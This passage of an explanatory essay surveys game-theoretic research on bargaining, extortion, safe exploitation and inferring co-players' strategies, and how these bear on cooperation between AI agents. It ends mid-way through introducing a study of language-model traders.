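Here d₁ and d₂ are the demands and r₂ is player 2's rate of impatience. Player 1's rate depends on player 2's impatience because that rate must keep player 2 indifferent between waiting and giving in.

Only rational players give in, so each day without a concession makes it more likely that a player is obstinate. That probability rises from 10% to 31% after 30 days and reaches 100% after 61 days, by which time any rational player would have conceded. If both players are obstinate, they never agree.

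The long wait destroys about four of the ten points. A rational player is always indifferent between waiting and giving in, so it expects only three points from the whole negotiation, the same as it would get by accepting the other's demand at the start.

A smaller demand strengthens a player's position. If player 2 asks for 6 instead of 7, player 1 loses less by giving in, and the daily concession rates become 5% for player 1 and 6.7% for player 2. Player 1 would then become certain that player 2 is obstinate after about 35 days, while player 2 would need about 46 days to become certain about player 1. Abreu and Gul prove that both must become certain at the same time, since no rational player keeps waiting for someone it knows to be obstinate. Player 1 therefore has to give in immediately with 44% probability. Player 2 expects 4.3 points and player 1 expects 4, so both do better than when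 they each demanded 7.

This effect gets stronger as obstinate types become rarer. If each player had only a one-in-a-million chance of being obstinate, player 1 would give in immediately 97% of the time. Abreu and Gul show that delay vanishes as the chance of obstinacy approaches zero. If there are also enough different obstinate types to imitate, the players' shares are inversely proportional to their impatience, so a player who is twice as impatient as the other gets half as much. But the result depends on how simple the obstinate types are. With a slightly broader class of types, almost any division and any length of delay can occur in equilibrium.

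A player has a large advantage if it is the only one that might be obstinate. The survey *Reputational Bargaining* describes an earlier result by Roger Myerson, in which one player has a small chance of being committed to a fixed share. When both players are patient, that player gets nearly all of that share, however much delay hurts each side. This puts an agent at a disadvantage if its co-players know that it is flexible. A program that always responds optimally to its beliefs can't pass as obstinate if its code is published.

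Some real bargaining fits these models. According to *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines*, many deals come just before a deadline because bargainers imitate obstinate types, each holding out in the hope that the other will give in first. Backus and colleagues found in 2020 that many negotiations on eBay's Best Offer platform end in disagreement after a delay. That is hard to explain if obstinate bargainers are extremely rare, so the wasteful case with a 10% chance may be more realistic than the limit in which delay vanishes.

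### Extortion

An agent can also exploit a co-player that predicts it correctly. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that force a fixed relationship between the two players' average payoffs. With the payoffs used before (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 5 and 0 if only one defects), an extortionate strategy can ensure that:

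extortioner's payoff − 1 = 3 × (co-player's payoff − 1)

Of everything the two earn above the payoff for mutual defection, the extortioner gets three quarters. It needs only to remember the last round. Using the formulas in *Outlearning extortioners* (Chen and Fu, 2023), one such strategy cooperates with these probabilities:

| Last round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 85% |
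| Only the extortioner cooperated | 50% |
| Only the co-player cooperated | 27% |
| Both defected | 0% |

The more a co-player cooperates with an extortioner, the more it earns, but the extortioner's lead also grows. If the co-player always defects, both get 1 point a round. If it cooperates at random half the time, it gets 1.52 and the extortioner gets 2.56. If it always cooperates, it gets 1.91 and the extortioner gets 3.73.

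A co-player that adjusts its behaviour to raise its own payoff will drift towards full cooperation with an extortioner. A Bayesian agent will also cooperate fully if its candidate set includes the extortioner and it looks far enough ahead, because full cooperation is the best response to extortion. Identifying the extortioner faster only makes the agent start cooperating fully sooner.

The agent can avoid extortion only by considering how the extortioner chose its strategy. If the extortioner would switch strategies once extortion stopped working, the agent has a reason to refuse. Press and Dyson conclude that a player with a theory of mind about the other faces an ultimatum game, in which one side proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with little. Two extortioners who play each other get only 1 point each.

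### Teaching a learner what to expect

Similar tactics work on a co-player that learns from experience. Suppose two players repeat the simultaneous version of the ten-point game and have both demanded 5 in each of the first ten rounds. One of them uses fictitious play, so it makes the demand that would have earned it the most against the other's past demands. The other player starts demanding 7. For seven rounds both get nothing, because the learner still expects more from demanding 5 than from demanding 3. After that, 3 becomes its best demand, and it demands 3 from then on. The stubborn player has given up 35 points but now gets 2 more per round than it did before, so it comes out ahead after 18 more rounds.

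The noise that Liu and colleagues add to fictitious play doesn't prevent this. Once its co-player has demanded 7 enough times, a noisy learner will mostly demand 3 too. It will have little regret, since 3 is the best fixed reply to a player who always demands 7. A low-regret guarantee keeps a learner from overlooking patterns in its co-player's moves, but it doesn't protect the learner from a co-player that creates those patterns on purpose.

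In *The Gift Exchange Game*, Damer, Gini and Rosenschein (2019) designed a simple game for studying this kind of influence and used a computer search to find the best strategies for steering a learning co-player towards a preferred action. In *Cooperation in Games* (2019), Damer reports that the best strategy depends on how much the agent values the future and on its prior over co-players. Teaching a co-player means giving up some reward now to gain more later, so an agent that expects to meet the same co-player only once has no chance to recover what it gave up.

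Exploiting a known rule can also require more than predicting the next move. *Broader Insights into Exploitable Strategies in Zero-Sum Games* (Blum and Dutz, 2025) considers co-players with behavioural biases in games where one side's gain is the other's loss. Such a co-player is fairly easy to predict with a "halving algorithm", which chooses the move predicted by most of the remaining candidate rules, then discards the rules that were wrong. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so 16 candidates allow at most four mistakes.

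An agent that has to learn the winning replies by watching its co-player needs a co-player that eventually plays them. A fictitious player will, because it ends up playing the best response to any move the agent keeps repeating. A player who commits the gambler's fallacy, expecting a move because it hasn't come up lately, may never play them. Blum and Dutz conclude that an agent can't consistently exploit some players of this kind.

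### Limiting what a wrong belief can cost

An agent that wants to exploit others without becoming exploitable itself can limit how far it trusts its beliefs about them. In *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs*, Li, Handina and colleagues (2024) calculated how much an agent gives up by being this cautious. In their version of matching pennies, the agent wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 otherwise. The safe strategy, showing each side half the time, guarantees an average of zero. The agent gives a weight of λ to the best response to its belief and 1 − λ to the safe strategy.

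If the co-player always shows heads and the agent believes this, the agent earns λ, 1 − λ less than it could have. If the agent believes the opposite, it loses λ, 1 + λ less than it could have earned. The two shortfalls always add up to 2, and Li, Handina and colleagues prove that no strategy can improve on this trade-off. In larger games, their guarantee also depends on how much the candidate strategies differ, because mistaking one type for another reduces the agent's payoff only slightly if the two behave almost alike.

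Repeated play gives the agent more room to exploit a co-player safely. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain average payoff, called the value of the game. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, define safe exploitation as trying to profit from a co-player's mistakes while still guaranteeing at least that value. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, studied agents that use the history of the match to determine how much they can safely risk. For instance, an agent that has gained 3 points above the value of the game from a co-player's mistakes can risk those 3 points to exploit further mistakes. In matching pennies, however, the safe strategy earns an average of zero against every co-player, so the agent never accumulates gains it can risk.

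Simply mixing a safe strategy with a best response often makes poor use of the allowed exploitability, because the mixture keeps the best response's weaknesses. A restricted Nash response does better. To compute it, the agent assumes that its co-player follows the predicted strategy with probability p and otherwise plays as well as possible against the agent, then finds its own best strategy under that assumption. In one example from *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026), a restricted Nash response with p = 0.5 captured 46% of a full best response's gain with only 6% of the best response's exploitability.

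Li and Huang's agent starts from an equilibrium strategy and counts the co-player's moves. It treats a deviation from equilibrium as real only when statistical error is very unlikely to explain it. It then computes restricted responses for several values of p. Before using a response, it calculates how much a perfect adversary could win against it, and rejects the response if that amount exceeds a fixed limit. A mistaken model of the co-player can make the agent miss a gain but can't raise its expected loss above the limit.

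In a small poker game, this agent gained 6.2 times as much as one that waited for enough evidence to switch to a full best response. It stayed within its budget throughout 36,000 test hands in three games. A simple mixture based on the same evidence exceeded the budget by a factor of about 14. But the agent needs a lot of evidence. Matches lasted 800 hands, and in the largest game that was often too little data to confirm any deviation. The first check came after 40 hands, so a negotiation with ten offers would end long before it.

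In large games, nobody can compute an exact equilibrium to fall back on. Jeary and Turrini therefore measure safety against the worst payoff the agent's starting strategy could get. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) proposes a similar standard, under which adapting to a co-player must not make the agent more exploitable than it already was.

Methods that protect the value of the game were designed for zero-sum games, and the minimum they guarantee is of little use in a negotiation. In the ten-point game, a co-player can refuse every offer, so an agent can guarantee itself no more than zero points. Any strategy meets that minimum, including one that gives in to every bluff.

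Damer and Gini, in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, adapted restricted responses to games in which the players' interests partly agree. Their method has two settings, the prediction weight and the risk factor. The agent assumes that the prediction is right with probability p, the prediction weight, and that otherwise the co-player will play the best response to the agent's strategy. The risk factor is the most the agent is willing to lose, relative to what it could guarantee, if the co-player makes the worst possible move. Damer reports that the method performed well even when its predictions came from fictitious play, which was deliberately chosen as a poor predictor.

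In bargaining, though, preparing for a co-player that responds optimally can make the agent greedier. Suppose the agent predicts a demand of 5 in the simultaneous ten-point game. Demanding 5 earns 5 whether the prediction is right or the co-player responds optimally. Demanding 9 earns nothing if the prediction is right, but earns 9 if the co-player responds optimally, since the co-player will then demand only 1. The agent should demand 9 if it thinks its prediction has less than a 44% chance of being right. Two agents that both reason this way will both demand 9 and get nothing.

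### Making bluffs and threats unprofitable

An agent loses less to a selfish co-player if it limits its generosity. In Damer and Gini's work on attitudes, the agent estimates how much weight the co-player gives to the agent's payoff, then gives the co-player's payoff a weight 0.1 higher. Two such agents raise each other's weights step by step until they cooperate fully. A co-player that cares only about itself gets a weight of 0.1, so the agent gives up a point only when the co-player gains at least ten.

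Damer points out that a co-player can still exploit this by looking for games in which it gives up nothing by making a friendly-looking move, and so earning a reputation for kindness. An agent that counted only favours that required a sacrifice as evidence would be harder to fool, but slower to recognise a real cooperator.

Randomising can remove the incentive to bluff. Suppose that holding firm twice delays a deal by two rounds, each of which reduces its value by 5%, and that a Conceder could otherwise have 5 points immediately. If the agent responds to two holds by sometimes offering 7 and otherwise offering 5, a Conceder gains from bluffing only if the chance of getting 7 is above 27%, so at 27% it has no reason to bluff. However, real Hardliners now refuse about half the time, and after two holds the agent earns 2.45 points on average instead of the 3 it could have by always offering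 7.

The agent must also stick to this plan even when it has a reason to deviate. Once Conceders have stopped bluffing, two holds are again good evidence of a Hardliner, and the agent would earn more by offering 7 every time. But if co-players expect it to do that, Conceders will start bluffing again. An agent that can't bind itself therefore needs a reputation for keeping to its policy, a little like the monopolist that fights early entrants.

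The strictest version of this defence is to refuse to reward threats at all. Chen and Fu looked for fixed strategies that are "unbending", meaning that an extortioner earns less against them the larger the share it demands. Generous strategies are one example. A generous player might always cooperate after both players cooperated, 80% of the time after only it defected, 30% after only the other player defected, and 20% after both defected. Against this player, an extortioner earns 2.20 points a round if it insists on three times the co-player's gain, 2.33 if it insists on twice the gain, and 3 if it accepts an equal split.

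A player that refuses to give in to an extortioner gets 1.40 points a round during the stand-off, compared with 1.91 if it gave in. If the extortioner then switches to a fair strategy, the player gets 3 points a round. Refusing earns more overall than giving in if the fair period lasts at least 47% as long as the stand-off did. Against a program that never adapts, refusing earns about half a point a round less than giving in.

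People often refuse to give in to extortion, even when refusing lowers their own payoffs. In experiments that Chen and Fu describe, fixed extortionate programs earned more than their human co-players, but the people cooperated much less than maximising their own payoffs would have required. The outcome changed in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, where researchers paid human extortioners a bonus for beating the other player. The extortioners then had less reason to give in, and their co-players sometimes stopped trying to discipline them, though occasional defections still reduced the extortioners' earnings.

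## Does predicting co-players lead to cooperation?

A player that can predict its co-player may use this ability to reach more deals or to take a larger share of each one. To show which effect is stronger, an experiment must change how well a player predicts without changing its goal. Google DeepMind's experiment with people changed both at once, but later studies with simulated players help separate the effects of prediction from those of the goal.

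### Deal or No Deal with people

In *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search with Generative Models*, the researchers paid people ten cents a point to play Deal or No Deal. They assigned participants at random to play either one another or five trained agents. In the first group, 217 people completed 483 games and never played the same person twice. In the second, 129 people played each agent once, in random order, and completed 547 games.

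One agent was a DQN that learned by playing against itself, without search or explicit beliefs about its co-player. The other four were the two most competitive PSRO agents, the most cooperative one and the fairest one from the researchers' tournament between agents.

| People's co-player | Agent's points | People's points | Average of both sides | Nash bargaining score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 6.50 | 5.86 | 6.18 | 38.12 |
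| Competitive 1 | 5.49 | 5.14 | 5.30 | 28.10 |
| Competitive 2 | 5.54 | 6.00 | 5.76 | 33.13 |
| Cooperative | 6.17 | 6.71 | 6.44 | 41.35 |
| Fair | 5.98 | 7.39 | 6.69 | 44.23 |
| Another person | – | 6.93 | 6.93 | 48.02 |

The Nash bargaining scores use each side's average points, so the score for two people is 6.93 times 6.93.

Of the five agents, Fair came closest to matching the average score in games between people. The two sides averaged 6.69 points when a person played Fair and 6.93 when two people played each other, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap (6.34 to 7.01 and 6.72 to 7.14). People scored slightly higher against Fair than against each other, while Fair earned only 5.98. The researchers had chosen Fair because it produced the most equal payoffs in games with other agents, but it produced the most unequal payoffs of the five in games with people.

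DQN earned the most points for itself, although its lead over Fair could be due to chance. Someone who wanted an agent to bargain for them and cared only about their own points would have had no clear reason to choose one that infers its co-player's strategy.

These averages leave out games that ran out of time, which made up 15.2% of the games with agents and 6.3% of those between people. If each of those games counted as no deal, and the ones with agents were spread evenly over the five agents, the average for Fair would fall to 5.67 and the average between people to 6.49. This adjustment probably understates the agents' results, because they waited about ten seconds before each move, which used up much of the two-minute limit.

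The experiment can't show how much inference contributed. Only Fair and Cooperative kept updating their beliefs about the co-player, but they also differed from the competitive agents in what their search maximised:

| Search objective | Updates beliefs about the co-player during play | Chooses among its own stored strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Nash bargaining score | Cooperative, Fair | Not tested with people |
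| Own payoff, or own payoff minus a penalty for falling behind | Not tested with people | Competitive 1, Competitive 2 |

People may have done better with Fair and Cooperative because those agents understood them better, or because those agents sought deals that were good for both sides. Fair and Competitive 1 are the closest comparison because they trained with the same meta-strategy solver, but they still differ in both respects. The researchers suggest two possible reasons for Fair's success: a prior that covered many strategies, and its search objective.

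Inference didn't stop other agents from taking advantage of Fair. When Fair played Competitive 1, it averaged 4.43 points and its co-player averaged 6.70. Two copies of Competitive 1 earned 4.97 each. Fair did well by its own standard, since its result has a Nash bargaining score of about 30, compared with 25 for the two copies. An agent with this objective will accept a small share from a tough bargainer even if it has correctly inferred how tough the bargainer is.

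### Separating prediction from concern

Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, varied prediction and objective separately. Their agents play 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier: 3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 5 and 0 if only one defects. The agents are based on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent acts to bring about outcomes it prefers and to reduce its uncertainty. In this game, each agent values a move as follows:

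value = (1 − w) × own expected payoff + w × co-player's expected payoff

The weight w measures the agent's concern for its co-player, from 0 (none) to 1 (it ignores its own payoff). If the researchers switch on Bayesian inference, the agent uses weighted guesses, much as in Damer and Gini's method, to estimate how inclined the co-player is to cooperate, how much it reciprocates, how consistent it is and how much concern it has.

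When neither agent had any concern for the other, they never both cooperated, with or without inference. When both gave this concern a weight of 0.6 and used inference, they both cooperated in 95% of rounds. Albarracin and colleagues conclude that predicting a co-player is no substitute for caring about its payoff.

In this experiment, though, the agents looked only one round ahead, and that alone determines the first result. Suppose the co-player will cooperate with probability p. By cooperating instead of defecting, the agent gives up 1 + p points and its co-player gains 4 − p, so:

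advantage of cooperating = w × (4 − p) − (1 − w) × (1 + p) = 5w − 1 − p

If w is zero, this is negative for every p, so no belief about the co-player, however accurate, could give the agent a payoff-based reason to cooperate.

Planning further ahead can lead even a purely selfish agent to cooperate. Suppose it faces tit-for-tat, which repeats the agent's last move and is about to cooperate. Defecting in both of the next two rounds earns 5 + 1 = 6 points, while cooperating first and then defecting earns 3 + 5 = 8. An agent that plans two rounds ahead and replans after each one will therefore keep cooperating, provided it has recognised tit-for-tat. In the simulations, an agent with a weight of 0.3 on concern for its co-player cooperated with tit-for-tat 47% of the time when it planned one round ahead and 95% when it planned two.

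Longer planning slightly reduced cooperation between two agents of the same kind. When both had a weight of 0.4 and one planned three rounds ahead instead of one, mutual cooperation fell from 53% of rounds to 46%. Neither agent's next move depended much on what the other had just done, so the planner had little to gain later by cooperating now.

The benefit of inference also varied. With the co-player's weight fixed at 0.7, inference raised mutual cooperation by at most about six percentage points, from 46.9% to 52.8% of rounds, when the agent's own weight was 0.4. The effect was larger when both agents had the same weight:

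| Weight of both agents | Both cooperate, without inference | Both cooperate, with inference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| 0.4 | 28.5% | 53.0% |
| 0.5 | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| 0.7 | 99.7% | 99.1% |

The −p term in the formula may explain this, because it makes an agent more tempted to defect when it expects cooperation. Defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. Without inference, the agents in these tests behaved as if their co-player would almost certainly cooperate. A co-player with a weight of 0.7 nearly always does, so there was little for inference to correct. Two agents with weights of 0.4 cooperate less reliably, and an agent that discovers this becomes less tempted to defect.

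The simulation results fit this explanation. The agents choose partly at random, and cooperate with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−4 × advantage)). If two agents with weights of 0.4 predict each other accurately, each will cooperate about 74% of the time, so both will cooperate in 55% of rounds, close to the 53% in the simulation.

Another set of simulations in the same study seems to have started from the opposite belief. When inference is off and the weights are 0.2 for the agent and 0.7 for the co-player, mutual cooperation occurs in 1.8% of rounds in one set and 49% in the other. The formula gives similar values for an agent that is certain its co-player will cooperate (1.8%) or defect (50%). So beliefs can matter a lot in this model, and the measured benefit of inference depends on which default belief it replaces. Switching on inference also added a bonus for moves that would reveal the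 co-player's concern, which may explain some of the gain.

The results on exploitation are clearer. An agent with a weight of 0.6 played 100 rounds against a co-player that always defected. It predicted the defections almost perfectly, yet kept cooperating and earned nothing, while its co-player earned 5 points a round. The agent could infer how little its co-player cared, but could not change its own concern in response.

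### Concern that depends on belief

*Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) proposed an agent called the Bayesian Reciprocator, which infers other players' preferences from their behaviour. It values each player's payoff in proportion to how strongly it believes that player is cooperating in the same way as itself.

As a simplified example, suppose an agent uses the formula for the advantage of cooperating, but sets w to 0.6 times its probability that the co-player is a fellow reciprocator. It believes that reciprocators cooperate 90% of the time and selfish players 10%, and it starts with a 0.7 probability that the co-player is a reciprocator.

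| Co-player's moves so far | Probability of a reciprocator | Weight w | Advantage of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Cooperates | 0.95 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Cooperates, defects | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Cooperates, defects, defects | 0.21 | 0.12 | −0.65 |

After a good start, the agent forgives one defection because it may have been a mistake, but stops cooperating after the second. Tit-for-tat would retaliate after the first, and an agent with a fixed weight of 0.6 would never stop cooperating. The example leaves out the fact that a real reciprocator would also react to the agent's moves.

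Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe tit-for-tat and similar rules as inflexible automata because they react to a player's moves without any theory of that player's mind. The Reciprocator instead has general preferences over payoffs, so it can work out what to do in a game it has never played. This would be useful in a negotiation, where tit-for-tat needs somebody to define which offers count as cooperation. Giving up a delivery date, for example, might be a generous concession only if the co-player cares about delivery. The approach is meant to produce cooperation across a wide range of games, including ones where mistakes and uncertainty make other players' preferences hard to infer.

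An agent with conditional concern can still be deceived. In the simplified example, a selfish co-player could cooperate until the agent trusted it and then defect once without losing that trust for long. If it cooperated again in the next round, the agent's probability would return to 0.95.

In *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games*, Patra, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) studied a simpler way to respond to beliefs about a co-player. The player infers the co-player's strategy from its moves and adopts the most probable candidate as its own, whereas ordinary tit-for-tat copies only the last move. The Bayesian player doesn't look for a best response or put any weight on the co-player's payoff.

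Their players share a resource that can be rich or poor. A player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 10 points in the rich state, but only 2 in the poor state. Any defection in the rich state makes the resource poor. The researchers tried three recovery rules: the resource becomes rich again only if both players cooperate, only if at least one does, or always after one round. A match lasts ten rounds on average. The Bayesian player starts with a uniform prior over four probabilities, which are the co-player's chances of cooperating in each state after the Bayesian player has cooperated or defected.

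The researchers then simulated evolution in a population of 100 players who all defected at first. New strategies occasionally appeared, and those with higher payoffs tended to spread. Under all three rules, the population ended up cooperating more, and keeping the resource rich more often, when the new strategies could include Bayesian tit-for-tat. The improvement was smallest when recovery required at least one player to cooperate and Bayesian tit-for-tat appeared no more often than the other strategies.

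The choice of rivals makes this result less impressive than it sounds. To isolate the Bayesian player's effect, the researchers left out every strategy that plays tit-for-tat or always cooperates in the rich state. Each of the eight remaining rivals defects there whenever its co-player has just cooperated, so none of them could sustain mutual cooperation in that state. The simulation shows that the Bayesian strategy is better than these rivals, but not that inference is better than simple reciprocity.

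Patra and colleagues did compare Bayesian tit-for-tat with each of the two missing strategies separately, and it was vulnerable to both. Two Bayesian players occasionally defect against each other, which lowers their payoffs. Each player in the model opens by cooperating or defecting with equal probability, so an unlucky start can make two potential cooperators look hostile to each other, and ten rounds leave little time to correct the mistake. Players that always cooperate never have this problem with one another, but if they replace the Bayesian players, players that always defect can then invade the population.

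### Cooperation between selfish learners

Agents can also learn to cooperate when each is trained to maximise only its own payoff. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents this way in a Prisoner's Dilemma of 100 rounds. In each round, both players get 1 point if they both cooperate and nothing if they both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 points and the other loses 1.

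Each learning agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple programs drawn at random. Each program had five fixed probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents weren't told whom they faced, so they had to work it out from the moves.

The researchers used two training methods. One, advantage actor-critic (A2C), is a standard form of trial and error with no explicit model of the co-player. The other, predictive policy improvement (PPI), trains a neural network to predict everything in the game, including the agent's own moves. It is a practical approximation of the embedded Bayesian agents described earlier. The agent chooses its moves by adjusting its forecast of itself:

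P(a | history) ∝ p(a | history) × exp(β × Q(history, a))

Here p is the network's predicted probability that the agent will play a, and Q is the agent's estimate of the payoff from a, based on simulating the next 15 rounds. The researchers set β at 0.01, which keeps each change small. If the network predicts that the agent will cooperate half the time, and the estimated payoff is 10 points higher for cooperating than for defecting, the agent will cooperate 52.5% of the time. The network then trains on the resulting games, and the cycle repeats for 30 training phases in all.

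With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with one another. To find out why, Weis and colleagues took the process apart:

1. They trained an agent only against the random programs. It learned to identify each program during a game and to switch to a best response.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it.
3. They trained two of these extortioners against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation within a game, and further training then strengthened the habit.
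4. They returned to the mixed training, in which agents face programs and other learners from the start, and found signs of the same process. Partway through training, the agents opened games by trying to extort each other and then cooperated more as the game went on.

The second step depends on the victim's ability to infer the extortioner's strategy and adapt to it. Giving in is the best response to an extortioner, but a player that always defects never gives in, so it can't be extorted.

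The third step seems to conflict with Press and Dyson's finding that two extortioners earn only the payoff for mutual defection. Their extortioners follow fixed rules, so neither can give in to the other, but the ones that Weis and colleagues trained still respond to pressure, both during a game and through further training. Even so, the third step was unreliable with A2C, because the agents moved towards cooperation at first but fell back into defection in some runs.

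Two further experiments tested whether inference was necessary. In one, the researchers told each agent whom it was facing, by giving it either a program's exact probabilities or a label for another learning agent. In the other, they removed the random programs. Both experiments ended in mutual defection.

So the agents that were given labels identifying their co-players' type cooperated less. A likely reason is that an agent with a label can learn one way of playing against programs and another against learners. It then no longer has to discover each new co-player's behaviour and adapt to it, and a co-player can't shape the behaviour of an agent that doesn't adapt. In this experiment, cooperation came from the need to infer the co-player's behaviour and the responsiveness that came with it.

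The agents were also selective about when to cooperate. In games from partway through training, they mostly defected once they recognised a program that didn't reciprocate like tit-for-tat, so a program that always cooperated would have been easy to exploit.

Weis and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, PPI training has at least one stable point, where no small change to an agent's network would improve its predictions. Agents at such a point may either cooperate or defect, so the evidence for cooperation comes from the simulations.

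### From the Prisoner's Dilemma to negotiation

The studies seem to disagree about whether prediction helps, but each one changes something different:

| Study | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Deal or No Deal with people | Inference during play and the search objective, together | The game and the payment per point |
| Albarracin and colleagues | Inference, concern and planning depth, in separate tests | Each agent's concern during a match |
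| Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues | Concern, which follows the agent's beliefs | The general preferences that the agent applies to every game |
| Patra and colleagues | Whether Bayesian tit-for-tat can appear | Rivals that can't sustain cooperation in the rich state |
| Weis and colleagues | The variety of co-players and the need to identify them | Each agent's aim, which is its own payoff |

Better prediction can lead selfish agents to cooperate when they have 100 rounds in which to influence each other, but not when they plan only one round ahead. This is because prediction gives a selfish player a reason to cooperate only if its co-player can respond later.

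The process that Weis and colleagues found might carry over to a buyer and a supplier who deal with each other every month. It is less likely to work in a single negotiation with five or ten offers, which leaves little time to identify a co-player, put pressure on it and respond to its pressure. Hidden values make this harder still, because a negotiator may be unable to tell a real concession from a worthless one, whereas players in the Prisoner's Dilemma can see at once whether the other has cooperated.

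Bargaining also gives players more to disagree about than the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has one obvious cooperative outcome that treats both players equally. In the ten-point game, every division that uses all ten points is efficient, so two players who pressure each other might settle on five each or on seven and three, or get nothing if neither gives way. Abreu and Gul's model shows how much players can lose in such a stand-off. Weis and colleagues tested only the Prisoner's Dilemma, so it is an open question whether mutual extortion in bargaining would lead to fair deals or to deadlock.

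In another respect, prediction may be more useful in negotiation than these experiments suggest. Players in the Prisoner's Dilemma know which outcome is good for both of them, and fail to reach it because each is tempted to defect. Negotiators can also fail through ignorance, when one offers less than the other will accept. The last offer of the ten-point game shows the difference. Suppose the agent either knows its co-player's type or has only the original prior, and gives its co-player's payoff a weight of either 0 or 0.25:

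| Agent | Offer to Conceder, Hardliner, Matcher | Agent's average payoff | Co-player's average payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type unknown, no concern | 5, 5, 5 | 4.23 | 4.23 | 8.45 |
| Type unknown, weight 0.25 | 5, 5, 5 | 4.23 | 4.23 | 8.45 |
| Type known, no concern | 3, 7, 5 | 4.83 | 4.03 | 8.85 |
| Type known, weight 0.25 | 5, 7, 5 | 4.53 | 5.33 | 9.85 |

Caring about its co-players changes nothing here if the agent doesn't know their strategies, because it can't tell which of them need a better offer. If it knows their strategies but doesn't care about them, it exploits Conceders, as before. An agent that both knows and cares uses what it knows only to make Hardliners a better offer.

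The amount of concern matters too. A weight above about 0.19 stops the agent from offering a Conceder only 3 points. Above 0.5, the agent would offer 7 points to a Conceder who would have been content with 5, and co-players would not need to bluff to get a generous deal.

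## Why does this ability matter for cooperative AI?

Cooperative AI is research on how AI can help people and machines improve their joint welfare. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed it as a field separate from AI alignment, which concerns whether a machine does what its own user wants. Cooperative AI involves two or more parties who may want different things, so solving alignment doesn't solve it. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that agents can serve their users faithfully and still end up in conflict if the users' interests diverge.

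Dafoe and colleagues group the abilities needed for cooperation into four kinds: understanding others, communicating with them, making commitments, and building institutions such as norms and laws. Understanding others includes predicting their behaviour and grasping the beliefs and preferences behind it, so inferring a co-player's strategy is part of it.

Whether understanding a co-player is enough for cooperation depends on the game. Suppose one researcher wants to work on a particular problem, and another is happy with any problem as long as they work together. If the second doesn't know what the first prefers, they may end up on different problems, and learning the preference is enough to prevent this. In a Stag Hunt, knowing each other's preferences isn't enough, because each hunter also needs to predict what the other will do. Two hunters each get 1 if both go for the stag, a hunter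 who tries it alone loses 1.2, and anyone who hunts hare gets 0. Going for the stag is therefore worthwhile only if the other hunter will do the same with a probability above about 55%. Talking beforehand can help them predict each other's choices. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Talking may fail here, because a driver gains by pretending not to have heard, but a binding commitment can settle who swerves.

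Dafoe and colleagues also doubt that an agent can learn a co-player's whole strategy from behaviour alone, because there are too many possible strategies and co-players have reasons to mislead. They think it often works better to infer the causes of behaviour, such as preferences and private information.

### Deals that fail through misjudgement

Some deals that would benefit both sides fail because one side misjudges the other and demands more than the other will accept. The most direct argument for better inference is that it would correct the misjudgement and save the deal.

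The premise about misjudgement is the weak one, because a trader who judges the odds perfectly may still risk a high demand. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) considered a seller with a private cost and a buyer with a private value, each drawn independently from a continuous range. They proved that if the ranges overlap, so that nobody can be sure a deal is possible, no bargaining procedure can guarantee every beneficial trade between rational traders who are free to walk away, unless an outsider puts in money.

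Suppose the cost and the value are each equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. Both traders write down a price, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. In the best equilibrium, the prices are:

buyer's price = 2/3 × value + $8.33

seller's price = 2/3 × cost + $25

A buyer who values the item at $60 bids $48.33 and a seller whose cost is $40 asks for $51.67, so they don't trade and lose a gain of $20. Trade happens only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least $25. On average, the traders get 84% of the possible gain, and no other procedure would do better without a subsidy.

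Getting both traders to be honest would require too large a subsidy. If the buyer paid the seller's stated cost and the seller received the buyer's stated value, neither would gain by lying, because each trader's statement would affect whether they trade but not the price that trader pays or receives. But the buyer in the example would pay $40 and the seller would receive $60, so somebody else would have to add $20, the whole gain from the trade. In this example, every procedure that completes all beneficial trades needs a subsidy at least that large on average.

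The theorem also covers alternating offers with any amount of Bayesian updating. Two fully rational traders therefore can't exceed the 84% by making inferences during play, because each already accounts for what the other will infer from its offers.

However, information from outside the negotiation can remove the theoretical limit on efficient trade. If past dealings establish that the buyer's value is above $60 and the seller's cost is below $50, a fixed price of $55 lets every trade go through. Real negotiators may also fall short of the limit because they reason badly or overlook good trades, and better inference could help with both.

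*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when language model agents know more about each other. In one experiment, copies of the same model traded two goods with each other. In a separate auction, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price. The agents knew either how the others ranked the goods (in the auction, the order of the traders' values and costs) or the exact figures. The table shows the share of the possible gains they achieved.

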